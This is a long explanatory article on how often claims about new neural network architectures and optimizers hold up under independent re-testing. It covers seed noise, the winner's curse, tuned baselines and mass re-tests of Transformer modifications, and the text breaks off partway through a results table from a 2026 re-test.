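# How often striking machine learning architecture claims survive independent scrutiny

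## What an architecture claim says and what it means for it to survive

The architecture of a neural network is its design: which operations the network performs and how they connect. It does not include the data the network learns from or the procedure that trains it. Researchers and companies regularly propose new architectures and, more often, changes to one part of an existing architecture. Many of these proposals come with striking claims from their inventors, such as that the new design beats the standard one, costs far less to run, or has inner workings that a person can read. It is hard to judge whether such a claim holds when somebody else tests it, because one announcement usually contains several assertions, and a test that settles one can leave the others unresolved.

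### Training, scoring and noise

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. A program first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the network's parameters, adjustable numbers that range from a few million in small experiments to many billions in commercial systems. Training begins with random parameters. The network makes predictions on a batch of text, then an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable, and this repeats over many batches. The loss is the average error, defined as the mean of −log(probability given to the correct token). Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, roughly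 six operations per parameter per token. The recipe is the combination of the optimizer, the learning rate (how large each adjustment is), the data, the batch size and the other settings.

The Transformer has been the standard architecture for language models since 2017. It is a stack of similar layers, each with two main parts. For each token, the attention part computes weights for other tokens, uses the softmax function to make the weights positive and sum to one, and takes a weighted average of the information in those tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Because every pair of tokens needs a weight, the computation required for full attention grows with the square of the text's length, which is why so many proposals try to replace it. Other proposals change the feed-forward part, the normalization steps that keep the numbers in a workable range, or the residual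 connections that add each part's input to its output.

A baseline is the existing design against which researchers compare a new one. For a sense of scale, the baseline in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), trained at the Chinese company Tencent, has 1.2 billion parameters in 24 layers. Training it on about 23 billion tokens took some 16 hours on a machine with eight AI accelerators. Its downstream score, meaning its accuracy on tasks such as science questions and reading comprehension, averaged 48.3% across twelve tasks.

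Loss is easier to measure than downstream scores, and much architecture research measures only loss. Researchers disagree about how safe this is. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier work showing that models trained on the same data with equal loss have equal capabilities, whatever their architecture. However, Zhao and colleagues tested a replacement for softmax that raised loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. Both findings can be true, since the losses were not equal, but anyone who looked only at loss would have judged that design to be close to the baseline.

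Chance also affects results. A number called the seed fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, so a different seed gives a somewhat different model. Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline with three seeds and got 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, a spread, or noise floor, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares estimating this spread to measuring one object twice, to learn how precise the ruler is, before declaring that two objects differ in length. In that project, the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

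The noise floor itself is often a rough estimate. With three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to about six times it, if scores follow a normal distribution. More runs would help, but *Signal and Noise* (2025) judges repeated training with new seeds too expensive for large models and proposes measuring how much scores vary between the last few saved versions of a single run. Evaluation can also add randomness when a model samples its answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when the same models were run repeatedly on small mathematics tests. One of those tests has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points.

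### Number, cause and property

A paper that introduces a new form of attention might report that its model scores 52% where the baseline scored 50%, that the new attention caused the improvement, and that the attention weights show how the model reaches its answers. The first claim is about a number, the second about a cause, and the third about a property.

The claim about the number is usually very narrow, though it looks like the easiest to test because anyone with the code can run it again. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, observed that a paper reporting its best single model claims only that one instance once reached that score, which no number of worse reruns can refute. Other people need to know how the design generally behaves, which takes several runs and a statement of their spread. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024)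 similarly distinguishes replicating a model's performance from replicating the research claim drawn from it, and criticizes official definitions of replicability for not making clear which they mean.

A claim about what caused a gain needs an ablation, in which researchers remove or replace one component, retrain the model, and measure how much of the gain disappears. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) says that authors too often propose many tweaks at once without an ablation, when sometimes just one of them produced the improvement. It also warns that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. An ablation can mislead if two components do the same job, so that removing either alone changes nothing, or if the training recipe suits the full design so closely that removing any component hurts performance.

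Scores measure properties such as interpretability and safety less directly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares a benchmark to an intelligence test, where inferring a trait of the test-taker from the score needs a justification that the score cannot provide. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can return the same result every time and still systematically miss part of what it should measure. Rerunning the code would not reveal that gap. A better test is to check what would follow if the property were real. People who have read an interpretable network should be able to predict its behavior on new inputs, or to change one behavior without disturbing the rest, and a robust network should withstand attackers who know how its defense works.

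### Five outcomes

"Survived" can mean at least five things, and it helps to keep them apart.

| Outcome | What has to happen | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The number returns | Someone reruns the authors' code and gets their score, within the noise | Whether the comparison was fair |
| The gain remains in a matched comparison | Old and new designs get the same data, the same compute or parameter count, and equal tuning effort, and the new one still wins by more than the noise | Why it wins |
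| The stated cause survives ablation | Taking out the component that the authors credit takes away the gain | Whether bigger models benefit |
| The gain persists at larger scale | The advantage is still there with more parameters and more data | Whether it repays the engineering effort |
| Others adopt the design | Teams with no stake in it build it into their own models | Whether it works for the stated reason |

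Each test provides the strongest evidence when it is independent, meaning that the people who run it neither proposed the method nor are paid by those who did.

Reproduction means rerunning the authors' code, while replication means testing the claim with new code, data or scale. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) describes replication as highly understudied, probably because rewriting a method from scratch takes so much labor. AI agents now do some of this work. In *RECLAIM* (2026), Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues asked four agents to recover one central result from each of 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The best agent succeeded for 41% of papers that had released code, data and trained parameters, and the best rate for papers without released code was 15%. These rates understate how many results are sound, since many failures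 were the agents' own, and failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget. Salunkhe and colleagues cite earlier work by Raff, who replicated 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

Equal treatment is hard to define in a matched comparison. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) recounts a finding by Dodge and colleagues that a researcher with a small tuning budget may conclude that a smaller model beats a bigger one, while a researcher with a large budget may conclude the reverse. The risk is greatest with small models. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of randomly drawn training settings came close to the best achievable loss in a model with 4 million parameters, against 28.1% in one with 134 million. A comparison that tries only four settings per design may therefore measure little besides luck in the search. Zhao and colleagues instead gave every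 design the same training recipe, with no separate tuning. This stops a favored design from getting extra tuning, but it also penalizes a design that needs different settings, such as a lower learning rate than the baseline.

Scale deserves its own test for a reason that a standard formula makes plain. Researchers often model the loss of a network with p parameters, trained on d tokens, as

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ,

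where ε is a floor that no amount of scale removes and the other Greek letters are constants fitted to experiments. A design that only lowers ζ is worth the same multiple of parameters at every size. If it raises the exponent ι, its advantage grows with size. And a design that lowers both will win among small models and can lose among large ones, as long as the floor stays the same.

Small tests can understate the difference between designs or favor a design that fails at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM was 7.9 times less compute-efficient at a lenient loss target and 29 times less at a stricter one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found differences between designs in runs on 1 to 2 trillion tokens that were barely visible in runs on 100 billion. Conversely,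 one of the modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested clearly beat the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters but failed to train stably at 3 billion under the same recipe.

Adoption gives readers no experiment to inspect, but it is still some evidence that a component works, because a team that builds a bad component into an expensive training run wastes money. SwiGLU, a feed-forward variant proposed in 2020, is now part of the baseline that newer variants have to beat. Lack of adoption is weaker evidence that a design fails, because a working design may be awkward to run on existing hardware, or its inventors may have kept the details private.

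### How twenty worthless ideas produce one good result

Suppose twenty teams each try one idea for improving a Transformer, and none of the ideas changes the design's true accuracy. Each team trains its model once. The noise floor is 0.2 points, about what Zhao and colleagues measured. Because of the random seed, some models will score above the baseline's true score and others below it. How far above it should we expect the best model to score?

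The best of n runs falls below some score x only if all n do, which has probability F(x)^n, where F(x) is the chance that a single run falls below x. From this Bajgar and colleagues derive the expected best score,

∫ x · n · f(x) · F(x)^(n−1) dx,

with f the density that belongs to F. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 they get 1.163 for five runs and 1.539 for ten. For twenty the integral comes to 1.87, and 1.87 × 0.2 is about 0.37 points. The lucky team writes a paper reporting a gain of that size, and the other nineteen have nothing to report. Nobody has cheated. If a skeptic reruns the team's code with the same seed, the number may well return; with a fresh seed the expected gain is zero.

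Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The winning candidate's observed performance is too high on average, and Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that ordinary error bars around it are then invalid. The curse also occurs when the ideas differ in real merit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement, on a fresh test set, as (1 − h²) · σ · κ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, κ is the expected maximum from above (1.87 for twenty candidates), and h² is the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences between the ideas. With worthless ideas, h² is zero and the formula gives 0.37 again. If the true gains instead average zero but vary as much as the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points each, h² is one half and σ is 0.28. On average,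 the winner then appears to gain 0.53 points but really gains 0.26.

Harmful ideas can also look like improvements. Under the same noise, an idea that truly makes results 0.2 points worse has a 16% chance of doing so. When it does, its measured effect is about 0.31 points too high on average, so it seems to improve results by 0.1 points.

More seeds reduce the problem, and so does a stricter threshold. A common rule for a single test requires a difference of about two standard deviations, here 0.4 points, but with twenty worthless ideas the chance that at least one meets that threshold is better than one in three. The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated rate of false alarms by the number of tests, which for twenty tests raises the threshold to about three standard deviations, or 0.6 points. Readers can apply it only if they know how many ideas the field tried, and papers seldom report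 even their own number of runs. Statistical testing of any kind has been rare. Bajgar and colleagues searched the 194 papers of ICLR 2017, another major conference, and found terms related to hypothesis testing in 11. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks from 2018 to 2024, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

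### Why "how often" has no exact answer

Measuring how often architecture claims survive would require drawing a random sample of them and putting each through a matched comparison, which nobody has done. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 empirical papers and had an AI agent compare each paper with its code. Of these, 87 had released code, and the agent located code producing every result it traced for only 8%. This shows how much of the evidence can be inspected, not whether the gains are real, and most of the papers are not about architectures.

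Broader reproduction efforts report very different results, partly because they count different things. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes a review by SAI, a group co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan. SAI examined all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at the ICML 2026 conference and completed 105 reproductions. In 8 of them, more than 80% of the paper's claims were reproduced. That summer the AI company Hugging Face ran a public drive to reproduce papers from the same conference, and its *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) invited participants to choose which papers to work on. According to Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, an automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers examined and found at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Some of the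 supposed falsifications turned out to be wrong.

People who check individual claims also choose their targets, usually famous papers or results that look too good. *Position* (2025), which argues that conferences should open a track for refutations, includes an award-winning paper from ICML 2022 in its list of contested work. A sample of suspicious papers will make the field look worse than it is. A sample of famous papers could bias the figure in either direction, since a design may be famous because it works well or because its reported results were inflated. Even systematic re-tests involve choice. Zhao and colleagues state that their twenty methods are neither a census nor a random sample, and they apply the phrase "most modifications do not transfer" only to that set.

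## Audits in other parts of deep learning

Before the Transformer, the LSTM was the usual baseline for language models, and researchers regularly announced successors with better scores. Two of these were the Recurrent Highway Network, which applies several processing steps to each token, and NAS, a design that an automated search selected from thousands of candidates. On the Penn Treebank, a small text collection used as a standard test, their published perplexities were 65.4 and 64.0, compared with 69.0 for the best LSTM of similar size (lower is better). Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested whether the designs themselves explained this gap.

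They gave every design the same number of parameters and used a program called Google Vizier to search for good settings for each one. The search covered the learning rate, the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters toward zero), the share of parameters used to represent words, and several rates of dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the network during training to keep it from memorizing a small dataset. For a four-layer LSTM, the search took about 1,500 training runs.

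| Design | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |

Every design improved, but the LSTM improved by 10.7 points and the Recurrent Highway Network by only 3.2, which reversed their order. Melis and colleagues think the newer design had less room to improve because its inventors had already tuned it more, and they consider such tuning nearly unavoidable when developing a model. Changing only the settings could also have a large effect. On a second dataset, Wikitext-2, a one-layer LSTM's score improved from 76.3 to 65.9 when its settings were tuned for that dataset instead of the Penn Treebank.

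Melis and colleagues concluded that the LSTM, the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS are closely matched, which contradicts the claim that the two newer designs had overtaken the LSTM. Their results do not show that the LSTM is better, however. The team tried the LSTM at three depths but tried the Recurrent Highway Network at only one, with five processing steps where the published version had used ten. The LSTM led NAS by 1.4, only slightly more than the difference of 1.0 they treated as reliable. On a third dataset, where the models predicted text one character at a time, the differences nearly vanished.

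An audit of recommender systems, which predict the products or films a person will like from records of what many people chose, gave a harsher result. A simple nearest-neighbor method finds the users with the most similar records and recommends what they chose. The conference paper *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined recent neural recommenders. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to more methods, all from papers published at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018.

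Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues were able to reproduce 12 neural methods, and simple methods could outperform 11 of them. None of the more complex neural methods was consistently better than older learning techniques such as linear models. Each neural method was compared with a whole set of simple methods, any of which could outperform it. This is a fair test of a claim to beat the state of the art, since such a claim covers all existing methods, but it does not show that any single simple method is generally better than the neural ones.

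### Ten optimizers against a tuned baseline

Although the optimizer is not part of the architecture, optimizer research depends on the same kind of experiment: researchers train one model the new way and one the standard way, then compare their losses. The standard optimizer for language models is AdamW. For each parameter w it computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if w rose slightly, and then makes the adjustment

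w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − η · λ · w,

where m and v are running averages of the gradient and of its square, η is the learning rate, λ sets the weight decay, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v keeps the steps of different parameters similar in size. Some newer optimizers work on a whole matrix of parameters at once. One of them, Muon, factors a running average of the gradient matrix into U Σ Vᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the different directions in which the matrix could change. It then applies only U Vᵀ, so that weak directions get as large a step as strong ones.

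Papers on new optimizers had typically claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested ten such optimizers against AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They suspected that earlier papers had used poorly tuned baselines, so they tuned all eleven methods the same way. For each of six combinations of model size and amount of data, they varied one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They then retuned only the settings whose best values shifted with scale, and for the largest models they extrapolated those values from a fitted formula.

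To convert losses into speed-ups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of training tokens and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's final loss. If AdamW would need 14 billion tokens where the other optimizer used 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

Many of the earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as fully tuned AdamW. Matrix-based optimizers reached about 1.3 times its speed on models below roughly half a billion parameters, and optimizers that adjust each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2 times. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best optimizer was only about 1.1 times as fast, and the speed-up no longer improved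 downstream scores, which averaged 67.15% for AdamW and 66.98% for Muon.

The optimizer Soap is an exception. Its inventors tuned AdamW separately and claimed a 1.4-fold speed-up, the published claim closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. But tuning the baseline was not always enough. Sophia's inventors also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program did not fully shuffle the training data, which lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. With properly shuffled data, Sophia gave no significant speed-up on models below half a billion parameters.

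The evidence that speed-ups shrink as models grow is weaker than the evidence against the 2× claims. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, on a 190-million-parameter model, then adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by explicit rules as the model grew. All three optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers kept the settings fixed, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

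Wen and colleagues may have undertuned Muon at the model size where its advantage looked smallest. As models grew, they readjusted only the learning rate for Muon, but for AdamW they also readjusted the weight decay, batch size and warmup (the initial period in which the learning rate rises). They checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues checked all four optimizers by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models, and found no better values.

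Later work by some of the auditors supports part of this objection. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) link the shrinkage to ordinary weight decay and propose holding the overall size of each weight matrix constant instead. At 1.2 billion parameters, they report a speed-up of 20–30% for Muon with this change and about 10% without it. However, they are testing their own method, and their comparison at 8 billion parameters uses manually chosen settings for both sides, a practice the 2025 audit had criticized. The best estimate of Muon's speed-up at around a billion parameters is therefore between 1.1× and 1.4×. Kimi's developers, who had published the 2× claim for Muon, trained their K2 model with a variant of the optimizer. This suggests that Muon works at very large scale, but it does not show how much it saves.

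The ranking among the new optimizers is also unsettled. Muon led in shorter training runs, but Soap and another matrix-based method, Kron, overtook it when models were trained on eight times the usual amount of data. In a separate benchmark, Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers, Mars and AdEMAMix, above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this ranking to small batches, which they say favor methods that average out noise. Yet *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which Mars and AdEMAMix scaled particularly well to large batches.

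These lessons apply at least as strongly to architectures, because optimizers are simpler to compare. In an optimizer test, both sides train the same network, with the same shape and number of parameters. Comparing architectures involves more choices, and so more ways to favor one side by accident. Wen and colleagues also found that training and test losses followed roughly the same trend for all their optimizers, whereas earlier work had found that this trend differed greatly between architectures.

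### How a comparison goes wrong

A researcher comparing two designs has to choose training settings for each, the baseline's size and shape, a random seed, and a way to initialize the parameters. A poor choice of any of these can make one design look better than the other when it isn't.

Out of habit, researchers often adjust a new design's settings over many runs while getting it to work, but take the baseline's settings from an earlier paper. If those settings make the baseline need twice as many tokens as it should, as the GPT-3 recipe did for AdamW in the worst case, a new method that is no better than a tuned baseline will look twice as fast. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that must be right for a strong AdamW baseline, from the learning rate to numerical precision. It also warns against the opposite error of running a new method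 with AdamW's settings and concluding that it fails.

Small errors in loss also produce large errors in estimated speed-up. If loss falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is compute, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute 1/α times as large. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05, so a 2% lower loss is equivalent to about 40% more compute. At that exponent, the disagreement over whether Muon's speed-up is 1.1 or 1.4 amounts to a difference of about 1.2% in loss, which a moderately wrong learning rate could easily cause.

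The shape of the baseline matters because a Transformer with a given number of parameters can be shallow and wide or deep and narrow. Atome-LM is a tiny language model for microcontrollers, and it is ternary, meaning that almost all its parameters take one of only three values. Its developers reported that it had 22% lower perplexity than a full-precision Transformer of equal size, about 60,000 parameters. They credited the result to Atome-LM's architecture, in which each layer combines a filter over nearby text, a running memory and a sparse form of attention, weighted by a router.

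In *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*, Veldanda (2026) re-examined the claim with 98 training runs on a laptop, using three seeds for nearly every configuration. After training on 16 million bytes of text, Transformers of almost identical size had losses from 2.835 (one wide layer) to 3.477 (six narrow layers). The routed design, trained at full precision for a fair comparison, reached 2.808. Its loss was 19% lower than the worst Transformer's and 1% lower than the best one's, and the 1% difference was within the noise. A researcher who tried only one Transformer shape could have reported either a large win or a tie, depending on the shape.

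Longer training changed the result again. With 130 million bytes, the one-layer Transformer went from best to worst of the three shapes Veldanda tested at that budget, and the routed design beat all three by at least 22%. The architecture had a real advantage here, but it didn't depend on the router. A simpler network with a running memory and no router had a 9% lower loss than the routed design, though with 5.6% more parameters.

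Veldanda added four of the five baseline shapes to the study only after the first had been tested. Picking the best of five gives the baseline an advantage from chance, which inventors often give their own designs too. The effect is probably small here, because the best shape led the next by 0.245 at the short budget, while changing the seed moved either one's result by about 0.03 or less.

The same project includes a new method that looked worse than its baseline when undertuned. Veldanda trained the routed model at full precision for 90% of the budget and switched to ternary parameters for the rest. With a conventional learning rate in the ternary stage, the final loss was 15.3% worse than with ternary training throughout. With a rate thirty times higher, it was 4.7% better.

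A result from a single seed can mislead even when one design leads throughout training. *Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) splits the vector that represents each token into three equal parts and rotates them by angles 120 degrees apart in every layer. To test whether the number three matters, Abu Ayyash compared this design with one that keeps the vector whole. With 123 million parameters and seed 42, the three-part version had a lower perplexity (16.06 against 16.17) and was ahead at all 30 measurements.

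Two more seeds reversed the result, with the one-part version ahead by 0.13 and 0.21. Its average lead over the three seeds was 0.08, with a standard error of 0.09, so the data show no difference. Seed 42 happened to be the best of the three for one version and the worst for the other, which, as Abu Ayyash writes, "maximally inflates the apparent gap". If seeds affect the two versions independently, a given seed has a two-in-nine chance of being the best for one and the worst for the other. The 30 measurements that had looked like strong evidence all came from the same two training runs, so they were not independent.

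The paper's main claim is based on a different comparison, in which the three-part design had 7.2% lower perplexity than a standard Transformer. That figure uses seed 42, the best of three runs. Using the average of the three reduces the gain to 6.6%, which is still far more than the variation between seeds. However, Abu Ayyash trained the standard Transformer only once and gave both designs the same settings instead of tuning each. The lack of separate tuning is a more serious doubt than the choice of seed, because tuning has erased larger gains than this one.

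Researchers often give both designs the same seed, hoping they will start from the same parameters, but this can fail. A program fills a network's parameters from a single stream of random numbers, in the order it builds the components. If a researcher removes one component, the next one receives the numbers that the removed one would have used, and the starting parameters of later components may change too.

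Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, report an example from a project in which a system of AI agents carried out the research. The system was training small models on at most ten million words. It tested whether removing some position-related terms from attention changed the benefit of showing the model short restatements of a text instead of exact repetitions. Although the two versions used the same seed, 53 of the 140 parameter tensors (blocks of parameters) they had in common started with different values. After the system copied the starting values of the common tensors from one version to the other, the estimated change in benefit went from −0.69 to +0.07, with an interval that included zero. The version without the position terms still scored lower overall.

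Copying the parameters makes the comparison fairer, but the second estimate is still inexact because the copied values are themselves one random draw, so repeated runs are still necessary. Melis and colleagues had already found that a model's score varied almost as much when they retrained it with the same seed as when they used a new one, because the order of the computer's arithmetic differed between runs.

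## Two mass re-tests of Transformer modifications

By 2021, researchers had published many changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) considered whether this was because the original design was already close to the best possible or because the changes helped only in the settings where their inventors tried them. The Google team implemented more than 40 modifications in one codebase and compared each with the same baseline. Five years later, Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models.

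Both groups concluded that most modifications do not transfer, meaning that gains reported elsewhere did not reappear under common conditions. The evidence is much stronger for some modifications than for others, and some of the 2026 results suggest the opposite.

### Google's comparison of 2021

The Google baseline was an encoder-decoder Transformer with 223 million parameters. One stack of 12 layers read the input text, and a second stack of 12 generated the output. The team trained each design on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on three specific tasks: SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tests), summarizing articles, and answering factual questions from memory. Separately, the team trained each design from scratch to translate English into German.

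All designs used the same settings, except that a few used a different optimizer. Where possible, the team kept either the parameter count or the amount of computation close to the baseline's. To measure chance variation, it ran each design five times for the first eighth of training. At that point the baseline's loss averaged 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

Most of the modifications that helped were minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using. The minor changes included new activation functions. In the baseline, the feed-forward part multiplies its input by a matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. A gated version computes two products from the same input, applies an activation function σ to one, and multiplies the two element by element, F₁(x) ⊙ σ(F₂(x)), so one scales the other. The gated variant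 SwiGLU lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 at almost the same speed. RMS normalization, a simpler normalization step, lowered the loss to 1.821 and made training 5% faster.

The Switch Transformer had the lowest loss, 1.758. It had 1.1 billion parameters but needed about as much computation as the baseline, because it contains many alternative feed-forward parts and uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. The mixture of softmaxes, which combines several probability distributions over the next token, matched the loss of RMS normalization but trained 36% more slowly.

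The Switch Transformer also came from the codebase used for the test, as did the Synthesizer, which supplements or replaces the usual attention patterns with learned ones. Narang and colleagues suspected that improvements depend on details of implementation. Inventors adjust an idea until it works with the defaults of their own codebase, and it may then fail elsewhere. Noam Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU and helped invent the Switch Transformer, was also a co-author of the re-test, as was Yi Tay, the Synthesizer's lead author. Another co-author had led work on sharing parameters between layers, and that method did badly, so co-authorship did not guarantee success. Still, other developers' adoption of SwiGLU and RMS normalization is better evidence for them than the re-test alone.

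Programming errors could explain some of the failures. The team asked the developers of 12 techniques to review its code, and six replied, all confirming that it was correct. The code for the other six techniques remains unconfirmed, and even correct code can be run with unsuitable settings.

Narang and colleagues tested how much settings mattered by tuning the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. Its inventors had claimed that it outperformed the standard Transformer. With the common settings, its loss after the first eighth of training was 2.40, against the baseline's 2.182. The team tried 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, the functions that control them, the learning-rate schedule and the model's width. Only two improved on 2.40, and the better of them reached 2.265, still short of the baseline.

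The team saw this as a sign that such models are hard to tune, but the search closed 62% of the gap, since (2.40 − 2.265)/(2.40 − 2.182) = 0.62. Some of that gain came from making the design more conventional, because both successful configurations cut the repetitions from 16 to 2 and slightly enlarged the model. Even so, a researcher who had seen only the first result would have greatly overestimated the design's disadvantage.

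The scores on fine-tuned tasks are harder to interpret than the losses, because the team repeated only the short training runs. Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 finished with a lower loss than the baseline, but 28 had a higher SuperGLUE score. Two versions with more layers and two with fewer all beat the 12-layer baseline on SuperGLUE, though their losses were almost the same. The baseline's score of 71.7 was probably low by chance. In a second series of tests, a model that appears to have the same design scored 74.1. The claim that most modifications failed to help therefore rests mainly on the losses.

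A low loss did not guarantee good answers. Transparent attention, which adds weighted connections between the layers of the encoder, had a final loss only 2% above the baseline's but scored 17 points lower on SuperGLUE. Its translations were slightly better than the baseline's.

### Ten architectures at several sizes

The 2021 comparison used a single model size. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, including several members of the earlier team, trained ten architectures at up to five sizes each. They describe a range from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, but most of the architectures covered much less of it. The largest model in their main results is a Switch Transformer with 29.6 billion parameters, only a fraction of which are used for each token. The largest standard Transformer had 2.9 billion.

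The best design changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had produced, had a slightly lower loss than the standard Transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49), even though it used more computation. The Performer, a linear-time model, had a higher loss than the standard Transformer at the smallest size, and the gap widened as the models grew. Moving up to the second-largest size, around 740 million parameters, from the size below it reduced the standard Transformer's loss by about 8% and the Performer's by about 3%. Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each design's loss as computation grew, and the standard Transformer's loss improved most steeply.

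They also found that designs with equal loss could differ greatly after fine-tuning:

| Model | Parameters | Loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 0.74 billion | 1.61 | 78.3 |
| Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text between layers | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 68.0 |
| MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in the encoder with learned mixing | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 58.9 |

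These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models with equal loss are equally capable, whatever their architecture. However, they come from encoder-decoder models that received further training, and may not apply to today's language models, which predict text with a single stack of layers. Tay and colleagues suggest that SuperGLUE tends to require comparing parts of the input, which convolutions, a type of local filter, handle poorly.

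A single fine-tuned score can also make a useful modification look harmful. A Transformer with a gated feed-forward part scored 4 points below the standard design on SuperGLUE at about 740 million parameters, but 1.4 points above it at 2.9 billion. Gating has since become standard. The gated model already had a lower loss than the baseline at the smaller size, so in this case loss was a better guide than the SuperGLUE score.

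Tay and colleagues advised caution about spending heavily on designs that drastically change attention. They did not tune each architecture separately, and they warned that they scaled up the largest Switch Transformer poorly. Their results are therefore better evidence that rankings change with size than that any particular ranking is correct.

### Tencent's update of 2026

Zhao and colleagues updated the method by starting from a modern single-stack Transformer, the 1.2-billion-parameter baseline described earlier, and judging designs by average accuracy on its twelve downstream tasks instead of by loss. They also estimated the noise floor from three baseline runs, then retrained some of the designs at 3 billion parameters. To check their hardware, they retrained the smaller baseline on a different brand of chip. The average score changed by only 0.01 points, although individual task scores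 changed by as much as 2.9.

The 2026 re-test covered 19 modifications, since its stated total of 20 includes the unmodified baseline. Ten of these change attention, three the feed-forward part, two the normalization and four the residual connections. The baseline already included SwiGLU and RMS normalization, which had both done well in 2021. This made the test harder than the Google team's, because a modification that only tied with the baseline added nothing to improvements the field had already adopted.

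Zhao and colleagues describe their set as separate from the earlier one, but both contain GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU. GeGLU and SwiGLU performed about the same in both re-tests. Their losses differed by 0.003 in 2021, and their average accuracies differed by 0.05 points in 2026.

At 1.2 billion parameters, six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations of the baseline's runs. Seven were within that margin and six were worse. The table shows the twelve that the team also tried at 3 billion parameters.

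| Modification | What it does | Difference at 1.2 billion (points) | Difference at 3 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
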